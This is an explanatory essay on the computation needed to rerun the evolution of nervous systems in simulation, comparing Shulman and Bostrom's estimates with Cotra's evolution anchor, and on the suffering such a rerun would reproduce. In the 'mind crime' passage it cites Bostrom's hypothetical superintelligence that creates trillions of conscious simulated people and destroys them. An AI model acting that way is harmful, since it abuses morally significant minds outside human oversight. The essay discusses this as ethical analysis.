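# Rerunning Biological Evolution in Simulation: The Computation Required and the Animal Suffering It Would Reproduce

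## What it would mean to rerun evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence, and a computer could in principle run the same kind of process again. A rerun of evolution is a computer simulation that repeats the evolution of nervous systems, from the first animals with neurons to human-level intelligence. In a faithful rerun, the most literal version, simulated animals with working nervous systems live, compete, reproduce and die much as real animals did. Nobody has carried one out, but several authors have estimated how much computation it would take, because the answer bears on how difficult artificial intelligence is to create. A few have also asked how it would affect the simulated animals.

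A rerun of evolution could start with the first neurons. Much of the work of evolution on Earth may have gone into chemistry, such as the molecular machinery by which cells obtain energy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that a programmer whose computer runs on electricity doesn't need to reinvent that machinery. If the insights that matter for intelligence lie in the structure of nervous systems, a rerun can skip everything before neurons, which leaves less than a billion years to repeat. But Shulman and Bostrom also cite Eric Baum, who argued in 2004 that some of the relevant progress came before neurons, in the way the genome itself is organised. On his view, a rerun that began with neurons would have to include a well-organised genome from the start.

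### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others for reasons other than chance. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes the process as a search that alternately expands and shrinks a population. It expands the population by producing new candidates through a simple random rule, such as mutation or mixing two parents' genes, and shrinks it by removing candidates that do badly on some test. In nature nobody sets the test. A hare that is slightly too slow for the local foxes gets caught, and the genes that made it slow become a little rarer in the next generation.

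Selection works the same way whatever causes the removal. *The selfish machine*, an essay comparing biological evolution with the evolution of AI systems, draws on Richard Lewontin's criteria for natural selection, which require only that differences in reproduction be non-random. A hawk that takes the slowest pigeons meets that requirement, and so does a pigeon fancier who breeds only from the birds with the finest tails. Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders because readers who had seen what deliberate selection could do to a domestic animal would find it easier to believe in the creative power of undirected selection.

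An evolutionary algorithm imitates natural selection in software. Suppose an engineer wants a program that makes a simulated robot walk. The computer generates two hundred control programs at random, lets each one drive the robot for a simulated minute, and measures how far the robot gets. It deletes the worse half, copies the better half with small random changes, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The distance measurement is the fitness function, the rule that decides which programs are copied. The computer scientist John Holland promoted this approach in the early 1970s, and its best-known form, the genetic algorithm, became a standard engineering tool. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* likens it to a general-purpose amplifier circuit to which the engineer adds one component specific to the problem. In the algorithm, that component is the fitness function,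 and the rest can stay the same from one problem to the next.

The fitness function takes little computation for walking robots, but for intelligence it is usually the most demanding part. Testing how well a brain works plausibly requires simulating it as it develops, learns and thinks, which means giving each candidate something like a life. Both the computation a rerun would need and the moral worry about it stem from this requirement. Removing a bad walking robot only deletes a short list of numbers, whereas in a faithful rerun a simulated animal with a working nervous system starves or is eaten by another simulated animal. Whether that matters morally depends on whether the animal is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad.

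### Units of computation

Estimates of the computation required use two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, and the number of FLOP measures the amount of computation. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures a computer's speed. Someone who adds up a shopping bill by hand at one addition per second works at 1 FLOP/s and does 3,600 FLOP in an hour.

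The numbers soon become too long to write out, so authors use powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, sixteen orders of magnitude faster than the shopper. The shopper would need roughly 300 million years of nonstop adding to match one second of the computer's work.

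A year lasts about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the K computer would complete around 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The conversion matters because some authors give the total computation a rerun would require, while others, including Shulman and Bostrom, give the speed a computer would need to finish within a year. For the same rerun, the speed is a number seven or eight orders of magnitude smaller than the total. Shulman and Bostrom also write the rate as "FLOPS", which a reader can easily mistake for the plural of FLOP.

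### Two arguments from evolution

The idea of using evolution as a guide to building a mind is about as old as the computer. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that programmers build a "child machine", teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages." He reasoned that an experimenter who could trace a weakness to its cause could choose a promising mutation instead of waiting for one to occur by chance.

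Later writers used the resemblance to predict that people would build intelligent machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that the existence of evolved intelligence should give engineers great confidence that they could soon produce it too. He compared this with flight, where birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air machines were possible before anyone built one. He also emphasized that fairly intelligent animals had evolved several times. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument in 2010. He reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long, and that they therefore probably will.

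Flight is a favourable example, though. Bostrom grants that engineers have also matched evolution at sonar and magnetic navigation, but he says they lag far behind it in other abilities, including self-repair, immune defence and growing a body from a single cell. The fact that intelligence evolved doesn't show which group it belongs to. He concludes that this fact can at most set an upper limit on how hard intelligence is to design, and that limit may be far beyond what engineers can reach.

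Shulman and Bostrom found two different arguments inside this line of thought and wrote out the premises of each. They call the first the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then engineers will not find human-level machine intelligence extremely difficult to build.
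4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably build it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long. "Non-hard" describes a world in which small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. The second premise is much less certain than it looks, because anyone who considers the question necessarily lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was.

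The third premise has a different weakness, because it relies on optimism about engineers that evolution provides no evidence for. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone optimistic enough about engineers does not need the argument, since that person would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution. The argument is therefore useful only to people who think engineers can probably do what blind search does easily but doubt that they can do much more.

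Shulman and Bostrom call the second argument the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with the claim that people will before long have computers fast enough to recreate, within a human timescale, all the optimisation power that natural selection applied in our evolutionary past. "Optimisation power" means, roughly, how much searching and improving was accomplished by all those generations of variation and culling. Its conclusion is that people will be able to obtain some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence, by running genetic algorithms.

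Only the second argument, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, requires anyone to rerun evolution, because it proposes repeating evolution's search. The argument from problem difficulty treats the history of life as evidence about how hard a problem is, and engineers could use that evidence while solving the problem in a different way. The argument from evolutionary algorithms also has an extra premise, which is the only one that a calculation could settle. This is why most estimates of the computation needed to rerun evolution appear in discussions of that argument.

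Proponents have disagreed about that premise. According to the Alignment Forum's short encyclopedia entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, some hold that the necessary computing power is well within range. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward simulation would stay out of reach even if computers kept improving at their historical pace for another century. The argument would then depend on how much computation a cleverly designed search could avoid. They found no good basis for estimating this, so they fell back on the argument from problem difficulty.

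Even the second argument does not require a faithful rerun of evolution, only as much optimisation as evolution performed. Shulman and Bostrom thought it plausible that an artificial environment unlike that of our ancestors, built to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, would work more efficiently than a copy of nature. The New Atlantis reported a talk in which Chalmers called simulated evolution the most plausible way to create an intelligence capable of making something smarter than itself, and said that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arise in a simulated world.

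### How the moral question arose

Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems out of software, have had similar ambitions for their own reasons. In *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life*, Thiel, Bergmann and Grey write that much of this work has the clear long-term target of evolving digital organisms in virtual worlds until they are as complex as biological ones, and perhaps intelligent and self-aware. They present that target as a reason to investigate the field's ethics.

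In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), characters let intelligent life evolve inside a simulated world called the Autoverse. In *The Dust Theory*, a list of frequently asked questions about the book from March 2007, Egan wrote that he most regretted his "uncritical treatment" of this idea. Some years after the novel came out, he had concluded that anyone who really did it would be morally bankrupt, because so many sentient creatures would struggle and die along the way. He did not object to using genetic algorithms to produce specialised programs for simple tasks, but he saw breeding and killing sentient programs by the million as a different matter, and he thought people might seriously try it before long.

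Egan's concern overlaps with an older one about wild-animal suffering, the suffering of animals in nature from causes such as hunger, disease, parasites and predators. Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, observes that theologians have long asked why a good God would create so much cruelty in nature. He proposes that future humans ask themselves the same question before they create new ecosystems on other planets or in virtual worlds.

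The best-known statement of the problem is on pages 187 and 188 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on how to give a machine good values. Evolution has produced creatures with human values at least once, so Bostrom considers whether programmers could obtain a machine with such values by evolving it. His first objection is that a powerful search may find something that passes the formal test but lacks what the programmers wanted. His second is that the process could reproduce nature's suffering. He quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote in 1995 that its yearly total is "beyond all decent contemplation", with thousands of animals at any minute being eaten alive, fleeing in terror, or dying of parasites, hunger, thirst and disease. Bostrom comments that no ethics board would approve nature's methods, and that people should not gratuitously reproduce such horrors in a computer.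 An endnote adds that Dawkins need not be saying that suffering in nature outweighs well-being.

Bostrom then warns that "mind crime" is especially hard to avoid when programmers use evolution to produce human-like intelligence, at least if the process resembles biological evolution. Mind crime is his term for serious harm done to morally significant minds inside a computation. He introduces it earlier in the book with the case of a superintelligent machine that creates trillions of conscious simulated people to study human psychology and destroys them once it has learned enough. People ordinarily assume that events inside a computer matter only through their effects outside it, so they can easily overlook this kind of harm. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) also defines mind crime in terms of an AI that creates conscious beings within its own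 mind and abuses them. In a rerun of evolution, human programmers could also commit mind crime, and Bostrom's warning about evolutionary methods plainly covers them.

He writes that creating sentient simulations is not always wrong, and that much depends on the conditions in which they live and how good or bad their experiences are. In another endnote he says that an equivalent result without the harm would be morally better, if it were easy to get. Otherwise, he suggests, the programmers might save their victims to file and run them again later in happier circumstances, which he compares to an afterlife. In this note he discusses digital persons and does not say what anyone would owe simulated animals such as fish.

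The warning describes something that could happen only if someone could obtain enough computation to run the simulation. That computation must cover every nervous system, plus whatever bodies and surroundings those nervous systems need, and the amount multiplies if evolution must fail on many simulated Earths before it succeeds on one. If someone could obtain that much, the next questions are what natural selection does to animals, whether simulated animals would feel any of it, and how much suffering that would add up to. An engineer might be able to leave out the predators, the parasites or the capacity to suffer, provided that intelligence still evolved without them. Someone would also need a reason to run the simulation instead of pursuing the same goal by the routes suggested by the argument from problem difficulty, which don't require any animal to live or die.

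## Counting the computation done by nervous systems

Estimating how much computation nervous systems did during evolution requires multiplying three numbers: how many neurons are alive at a typical moment, how many seconds have passed since neurons first appeared, and how many arithmetic steps a computer needs to imitate one neuron for one second. Shulman and Bostrom made this calculation in 2012. Ajeya Cotra repeated it in 2020 for a forecast of when AI would transform the world, and her answer of about 10^41 FLOP became known as the evolution anchor. Both calculations leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings.

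### Creatures and neurons

Another way to measure evolution's search is to count the creatures that took part in it. In 2004 Eric Baum estimated very roughly that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures had lived over the whole history of life. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he was arguing that evolution could not have relied on brute force, meaning a search through every possible genome. A simple calculation supports this. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which is one of four, and a stretch of only 66 letters can take about 5 × 10^39 forms. If 10^40 creatures had each carried a different version, they could have tried every form of that stretch, but not every form of a stretch one letter longer.

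A headcount is less useful for estimating computation. Shulman and Bostrom cite a figure of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single cells) alive today. That already exceeds the bottom of Baum's range, and none of those cells has a neuron. Animals with neurons are far fewer but still numerous. If 10^21 tiny worms had been alive at every moment for the past 600 million years, and each had lived for a month, about 7 × 10^30 worms would have lived in all. But a worm with three hundred neurons and a person with nearly a hundred billion each count as one creature, even though simulating the person's brain would take vastly more computation. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons.

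### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Shulman and Bostrom started with insects, because insects dominate animal biomass on land. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assumed that each of the 10^19 insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons in total. They then multiplied by ten to allow for copepods (tiny crustaceans that drift in the sea), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any one time. Humans hardly affect this total, because before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons among them.

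The cost of simulating each neuron depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom give these figures, all for running one neuron at its natural speed:

- An extremely simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents that produce a nerve impulse, takes 1,200,000 FLOP/s.
- A multicompartmental model, which divides the neuron into many connected segments and calculates the currents in each, takes another three or four orders of magnitude, or roughly 10^9 to 10^10 FLOP/s.
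- A model that represents whole groups of neurons could take two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple model, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer must run every neuron a billion times faster than real time. With 10^25 neurons, it needs 10^34 times the computing speed required to simulate one neuron in real time. The most detailed neuron model uses about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives a total of about 10^44 FLOP/s. The least demanding model uses 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34 FLOP/s.

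The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with the inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. Shulman and Bostrom do not show the multiplication, so we can only guess at the source of the error. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude for group-level models twice would produce exactly 10^31.

The mistake affects their conclusion that another century of hardware progress would not be enough. They say that ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would raise the K computer's speed by fifteen orders of magnitude, from 10^16 to 10^31 FLOP/s, which is just enough for the bottom of the printed range. That speed is a thousand times too low for the corrected figure of 10^34, so their conclusion holds across the whole range only after the correction.

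### Cotra's estimate

Cotra used fewer steps. Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes her derivation in full. She took nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny worms, to represent the average animal. She assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time and that each nervous system performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, or 10^25 FLOP/s for the whole population. She multiplied this by 10^16 seconds of evolution and got 10^41 FLOP.

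Cotra's figures for the length of time do not quite agree. She dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago and converts this to roughly 10^16 seconds, then a few lines later writes of "~1 billion years of evolutionary history". But 10^16 seconds is about 320 million years. Six hundred million years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds and a billion years is 3.2 × 10^16, so the total should be two or three times higher. She was rounding everything to the nearest power of ten, however, and a factor of three is small compared with the other uncertainties.

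Converting Cotra's figures to computation per neuron makes the two estimates easier to compare. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the best-studied nematode, has 302 neurons. If the average nematode has about as many, Cotra's population has 3 × 10^23 neurons, and each performs about 33 FLOP/s.

| Estimate | Neurons alive at once | FLOP/s per neuron | Years simulated | Total FLOP | FLOP/s needed to finish in a year |
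|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest model | 10^25 | 1 | 10^9 | 3 × 10^41 | 10^34 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed model | 10^25 | 10^10 | 10^9 | 3 × 10^51 | 10^44 |
| Cotra | 3 × 10^23 | 33 | 3 × 10^8 | 10^41 | 3 × 10^33 |

Cotra's total is slightly below Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate, but the agreement is partly coincidental. Shulman and Bostrom assume about thirty times as many neurons and simulate them for three times as long, while their simplest neuron model uses about a thirtieth of the computation per neuron that Cotra assumes. With her figure for computation per neuron, their population and timespan would give about 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times her total. The rest of their range, up to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, comes from more detailed neuron models.

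Cotra's stated aim was to add up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, including branches that did not lead to humans. Shulman and Bostrom also count every branch. Cotra's description of the nematode-like animals as our "average ancestor" can therefore mislead, because modern nematodes are distant cousins of humans and 10^21 is a figure for their whole phylum. A simulation of the human line alone would be far smaller, but it would lack nearly all the animals that our ancestors ate, fled from and competed with.

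### Why tiny animals dominate

A person has about 300 million times as many neurons as a nematode. But before agriculture there were 10^21 nematodes and fewer than ten million people, or at least 10^14 nematodes per person, so nematodes had hundreds of thousands of times as many neurons in total as humans did. Most other large animals are also too few to make up for their bigger brains, though the difference is smaller.

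Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018) is the most thorough attempt to add up the neurons of every major animal group. It multiplies each group's population by the neuron count of a representative species, such as *C. elegans* for nematodes and the great tit for birds.

| Group | Neurons alive today |
|---|---|
| Nematodes | 1.2 to 7.7 × 10^23 |
| Land arthropods, mostly mites and springtails | 1 to 2 × 10^23 |
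| Fish | 0.4 to 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | at most about 2 × 10^21 |
| Copepods and similar plankton | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Krill | 1 × 10^21 |
| Humans and domesticated animals | 6 × 10^20 |
| Wild mammals | 0.5 to 5 × 10^20 |
| Wild birds | 7 × 10^19 |

The post's total is between 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 neurons, about ten to thirty times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25. The post also gives a higher range of 1 to 3 × 10^24, which seems to come from an error. Its upper figure for nematodes, 2.7 × 10^24 neurons, would require 9 × 10^21 worms, a hundred times the number given for the ocean floor.

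Some of the entries are based on little evidence. Nobody had counted a springtail's neurons, so the figure of 5,800 comes from comparing its body size with a fruit fly's. For fish, the author had a neuron count only for the zebrafish and possibly the goldfish, and assumed that other fish brains are about as dense. The copepod figure starts from a single personal communication about a larva with 400 neurons.

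### Checking the populations

Biologists have counted small animals much more carefully since Shulman and Bostrom wrote. Older figures were often little better than guesses. Fayle and Klimes (2022) recount in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* that the first published number of ants on Earth appeared in a children's book, without a calculation. Many later figures were a percentage of a 1960 estimate of 10^18 insects, which its author thought was probably correct only to within two orders of magnitude.

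*Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the top 15 centimetres of the world's soil contain 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, with a margin of about 15 percent. It extrapolates from microscope counts of 6,759 soil samples from every continent, based on how the counts varied with climate, vegetation and soil chemistry. The neuron count on Eukaryote Writes Blog adds about 9 × 10^19 small animals on the ocean floor, most of them nematodes. Cotra's 10^21 is therefore about twice the combined total. She took the middle of a range from 10^20 to 10^22. The same range appears in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, a table that its author describes as amateur estimates.

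The counts are of animals alive today, but Cotra assumed that animals with tiny nervous systems were about as numerous throughout the past. That cannot be true of soil nematodes. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found that they are most abundant where the soil holds a lot of organic carbon. Nearly all of that carbon comes from plants, which spread over the land well after the first nervous systems appeared. Before plants spread, most nematode-like animals must have lived in water, and we cannot count them now.

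Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10^19 insects matches a later estimate of the number of soil arthropods, most of which are not insects. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and estimated that the soil contains 10^19 arthropods, to within a factor of two. More than 95 percent are mites, which are relatives of spiders, and springtails, which biologists no longer class as insects. Most of these animals are much smaller than a fruit fly and presumably have far fewer neurons, which is why Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that they have 1 to 2 × 10^23 neurons in total, while Shulman and Bostrom got 10^24.

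Ants have large brains for their size, but there are too few of them to make up the difference. Fayle and Klimes discuss a census that estimates there are 2 × 10^16 ants, a figure they consider almost certainly too low. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate 5 × 10^16, not counting ants that live in trees. At 250,000 neurons each, ants have a total of 5 × 10^21 to about 10^22 neurons, around one percent of the number Shulman and Bostrom assigned to insects.

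The tenfold allowance they made for other animals is harder to judge. Their list does not name nematodes, the largest group, but they may have been right to expect a large contribution from marine animals. Rosenberg and colleagues report that marine arthropods, mainly crustaceans, outweigh land arthropods by about ten to one. If marine arthropods had as many neurons per gram as land arthropods, the sea would contain another 10^24 neurons, hundreds of times more than Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates for copepods and krill together. This crude comparison suggests that the blog's total may be too low.

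Eukaryote Writes Blog also estimates the total number of neuron-years over time, where one neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. If neurons have been as dense as they are today since insects appeared 470 million years ago, the total is about 1.1 × 10^32. If the number of neurons instead rose and fell with the amount of carbon in plants and animals, the total is at most 6.8 × 10^32. Cotra's inputs imply about 10^32, close to the lower figure, while Shulman and Bostrom's imply 10^34, about fifteen to ninety times higher than the two figures. The population estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and perhaps by a hundred, but estimates of the computation needed to simulate a neuron vary far more.

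### What one neuron costs

Cotra assumed that some neurons do more computation than others. For the human brain she used 10^15 FLOP/s, which Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, attribute to Joe Carlsmith's study of how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. A human brain has a little under 10^11 neurons, so each performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, three hundred times as much as one of her nematode neurons. The figures differ because human neurons have a great many synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, and the computation a neuron does depends largely on how many signals it handles.

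The next question is which rate applies to all the animals in between. Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by seven billion people, got 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, and noted that this is close to the nematodes' 10^25. She concluded that the smallest and largest brains do roughly comparable amounts of computation today, and that small ones must have done most of it in the past, when there were few people or none. But she left fish out of this comparison. Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that vertebrates, nearly all of them fish, account for 1.5 × 10^31 to 5.3 × 10^31 neuron-years. If each of their neurons performed 10^4 FLOP/s, vertebrates alone would have done 5 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 FLOP, about 50 to 170 times the evolution anchor. This is a high figure, since a fish neuron may well do less computation than a human one. Tiny animals clearly have most of the neurons, but whether they also do most of the computation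 depends on how much each neuron does, which nobody has measured.

Simulations that scientists have already run provide another way to estimate the computation required. The fruit fly is the best case because its wiring is known in detail. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. Each simple model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the charge passes a threshold. Updating such a neuron 10,000 times a second, with ten arithmetic steps each time, takes 10^5 FLOP/s. The whole model therefore takes a little over 10^10 FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can provide. The figure per neuron is still a hundred times Shulman and Bostrom's figure for a very simple model, mostly because short time steps require more updates per second.

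In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with about nine million multicompartmental neurons and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds. Fugaku can perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the simulation used at most 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per neuron for each second of activity. This upper bound is a hundred times Shulman and Bostrom's most computationally demanding case, but the actual figure was probably lower because programs rarely use a supercomputer's full speed.

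The worm has the smallest nervous system of the three, and computers have long been fast enough to simulate it. Simulating all 302 neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley model would take 3.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which is less than a phone can perform. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues connected detailed models of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body that could move through a simulated environment. The difficulty in such work is finding out how each cell and synapse behaves, which doesn't add to the FLOP the simulation requires. In a rerun of evolution, those properties would have to arise through selection instead.

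Even the Hodgkin-Huxley worm needs 36,000 times as much computation as Cotra allowed. If every worm in her calculation needed that much, her total would rise from 10^41 to nearly 4 × 10^45 FLOP. With the simpler neurons of the fly model, it would be about 3 × 10^44. Her figure could still be right, because researchers choose a level of detail to suit the biology they are studying, whereas a neuron in a rerun would only need enough detail for evolution to build intelligence from it. Artificial neural networks do useful work with units much simpler than any of these. But nobody has evolved anything like an animal mind from units that use 33 FLOP/s each, so the low end of the range rests on an untested assumption that evolution can do without more detailed neurons.

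Multiplying Eukaryote Writes Blog's 1.1 to 6.8 × 10^32 neuron-years by the computation each neuron needs gives a plausible range for the total. The range is 10^41 to 7 × 10^41 FLOP at Cotra's 33 FLOP/s per neuron, 3 × 10^44 to 2 × 10^45 FLOP at the fly model's rate, and 4 × 10^45 to 3 × 10^46 FLOP with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Cotra's 10^41 is therefore a reasonable figure for a rerun whose neurons need very little computation. If evolution needs more realistic neurons, the total would be thousands of times higher, or more.

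### What the evolution anchor was for

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, forecasts when people will be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI, one with an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She did not propose that anyone rerun evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes her approach as treating computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, then how quickly computation would get cheaper, methods would become more efficient and companies would become more willing to spend.

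No one knew how much training it would take, so she used six comparisons from biology. Three concern neural networks comparable to the human brain and differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. The others concern the human genome, the computation a brain does in one lifetime, and the computation done by evolution. She weighted each comparison by how plausible she found it, and gave evolution 10 percent.

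Cotra's figure was meant to be a high estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt call it a "soft upper bound" because engineers who search at least as efficiently as natural selection should not need more computation than natural selection used. Forecasters who give the figure more weight predict later dates. Ahuja and Schmidt report that one critic, Marius Hobbhahn, would have cut its weight to 3 percent because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. They also distinguish how much computation evolution did from how much people would need to produce human-level intelligence by an evolutionary method with modern tools, which critics often confuse. Cotra's figure is an estimate of the first, and it covers only the neurons. Sempere agrees that a literal rerun would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, but objects that the neurons would also need a world to respond to, which her figure leaves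 out.

The forecast as a whole put the arrival of such systems around the 2050s, which now looks too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander wrote that most current forecasts put artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He credited Cotra with predicting that progress would come from using more and more computation, and with forecasting spending and the price of computing fairly accurately. Her large mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200 percent. Her main source was a paper on the decline in the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

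Cotra had expected effective computation, the amount of computing adjusted for better methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Alexander reports that it grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, the predicted date for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030.

Alexander also mentions a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who found a different weakness, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged how far the algorithms of 2020 lagged behind the brain by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they provided little evidence about AI in 2020.

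The evolution anchor had little to do with the forecast's failure. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-like system that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result. It therefore matters little that he misstates the evolution anchor. He gives it as 10^45 FLOP and describes it as the number of calculations in all animal brains throughout evolutionary history, but Cotra's number for that is 10^41. Ahuja and Schmidt list a figure of 10^45, but they attribute it to Ege Erdil, who worked from the energy that reaches the Earth and did not count neurons. It is impossible to tell whether Alexander confused the two. He also says that the anchor treated every animal except nematodes as a rounding error, and that this was correct, but by Eukaryote Writes Blog's count, land arthropods and fish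 together may have as many neurons as nematodes do.

The improvement in algorithms that upset Cotra's forecast lets companies get the same performance from a language model with less computation, but it does not reduce the number of steps needed to simulate a given worm. For a rerun, only growth in the amount of computing matters. Alexander's figure for that growth is also 3.6-fold a year, with the other threefold improvement coming from algorithms. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If the largest computations kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 2052. Reaching the amount needed for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons instead of Cotra's simpler ones would take eight more years.

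## Adding bodies, surroundings and an energy check

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP leaves out the bodies of her 10^21 worms, the soil they crawl through and the bacteria they eat, even though the worms' neurons respond to all of these. Sempere objected in August 2022 that nobody can calculate what a neuron will do without also calculating the stimuli that reach it. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which needed computation to track the board as well as to run the network that chose the moves. Unlike a Go board, which takes almost no computation to track, a habitat could take a great deal to simulate.

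### What a world would cost

Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, so he gave a very wide range. The low end is Minecraft, a video game with a landscape made of large blocks, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The high end is a whole planet, modelled as finely as forecasters model the atmosphere. For scale, he cited a £1.2 billion weather computer that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and he noted that simulating everything below the atmosphere would take more computation.

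Both figures are small compared with the computation estimated for rerunning evolution. Over the 10^16 seconds in Cotra's estimate, the Minecraft hardware would do 5 × 10^27 FLOP and the weather computer 6 × 10^32. Even the larger total is less than a hundred-millionth of 10^41. Ahuja and Schmidt did a similar calculation with an older Japanese machine, the Earth Simulator, and got 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is too high, because the machine could simulate a day of weather in 25 minutes.

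Weather models need relatively little computation because they are coarse. A typical global model divides the atmosphere into cells several kilometres wide, which are too large to represent the things a beetle climbs, eats or hides under. Most of the computation for an environment would go into detail at the scale of the animals, and the amount would depend on how many places or animals need that detail.

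In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Sempere's post, one commenter argued that simulating an environment with 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would barely change Cotra's total, since the animals in her estimate already perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Dividing the environment's share by the Earth's surface area of 5 × 10^14 square metres gives about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. Each ten-by-ten-metre square would then have the equivalent of a high-end graphics card to compute its physics. Sempere doubted that the world could be divided so neatly, because animals and objects move between squares.

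The same budget gives each worm only a few thousand FLOP/s. The commenter estimated that simulating every worm on its own graphics card would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP, but did not think worms mattered enough to justify this.

A worm could be simulated with much less computing power than a graphics card provides, but even a crude body would take more than Cotra allowed for the worm's nervous system. Suppose the body has 24 segments, and the computer updates each one 100 times a second with 50 arithmetic steps. That takes 120,000 FLOP/s, twelve times Cotra's allowance, and brings the total for all worms to about 10^42 FLOP. If the neurons needed the Hodgkin-Huxley model, however, each worm's nervous system would take 3.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and the same body would add less than a thousandth. Sempere's objection is therefore strongest against the lowest estimates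 of the computation neurons require.

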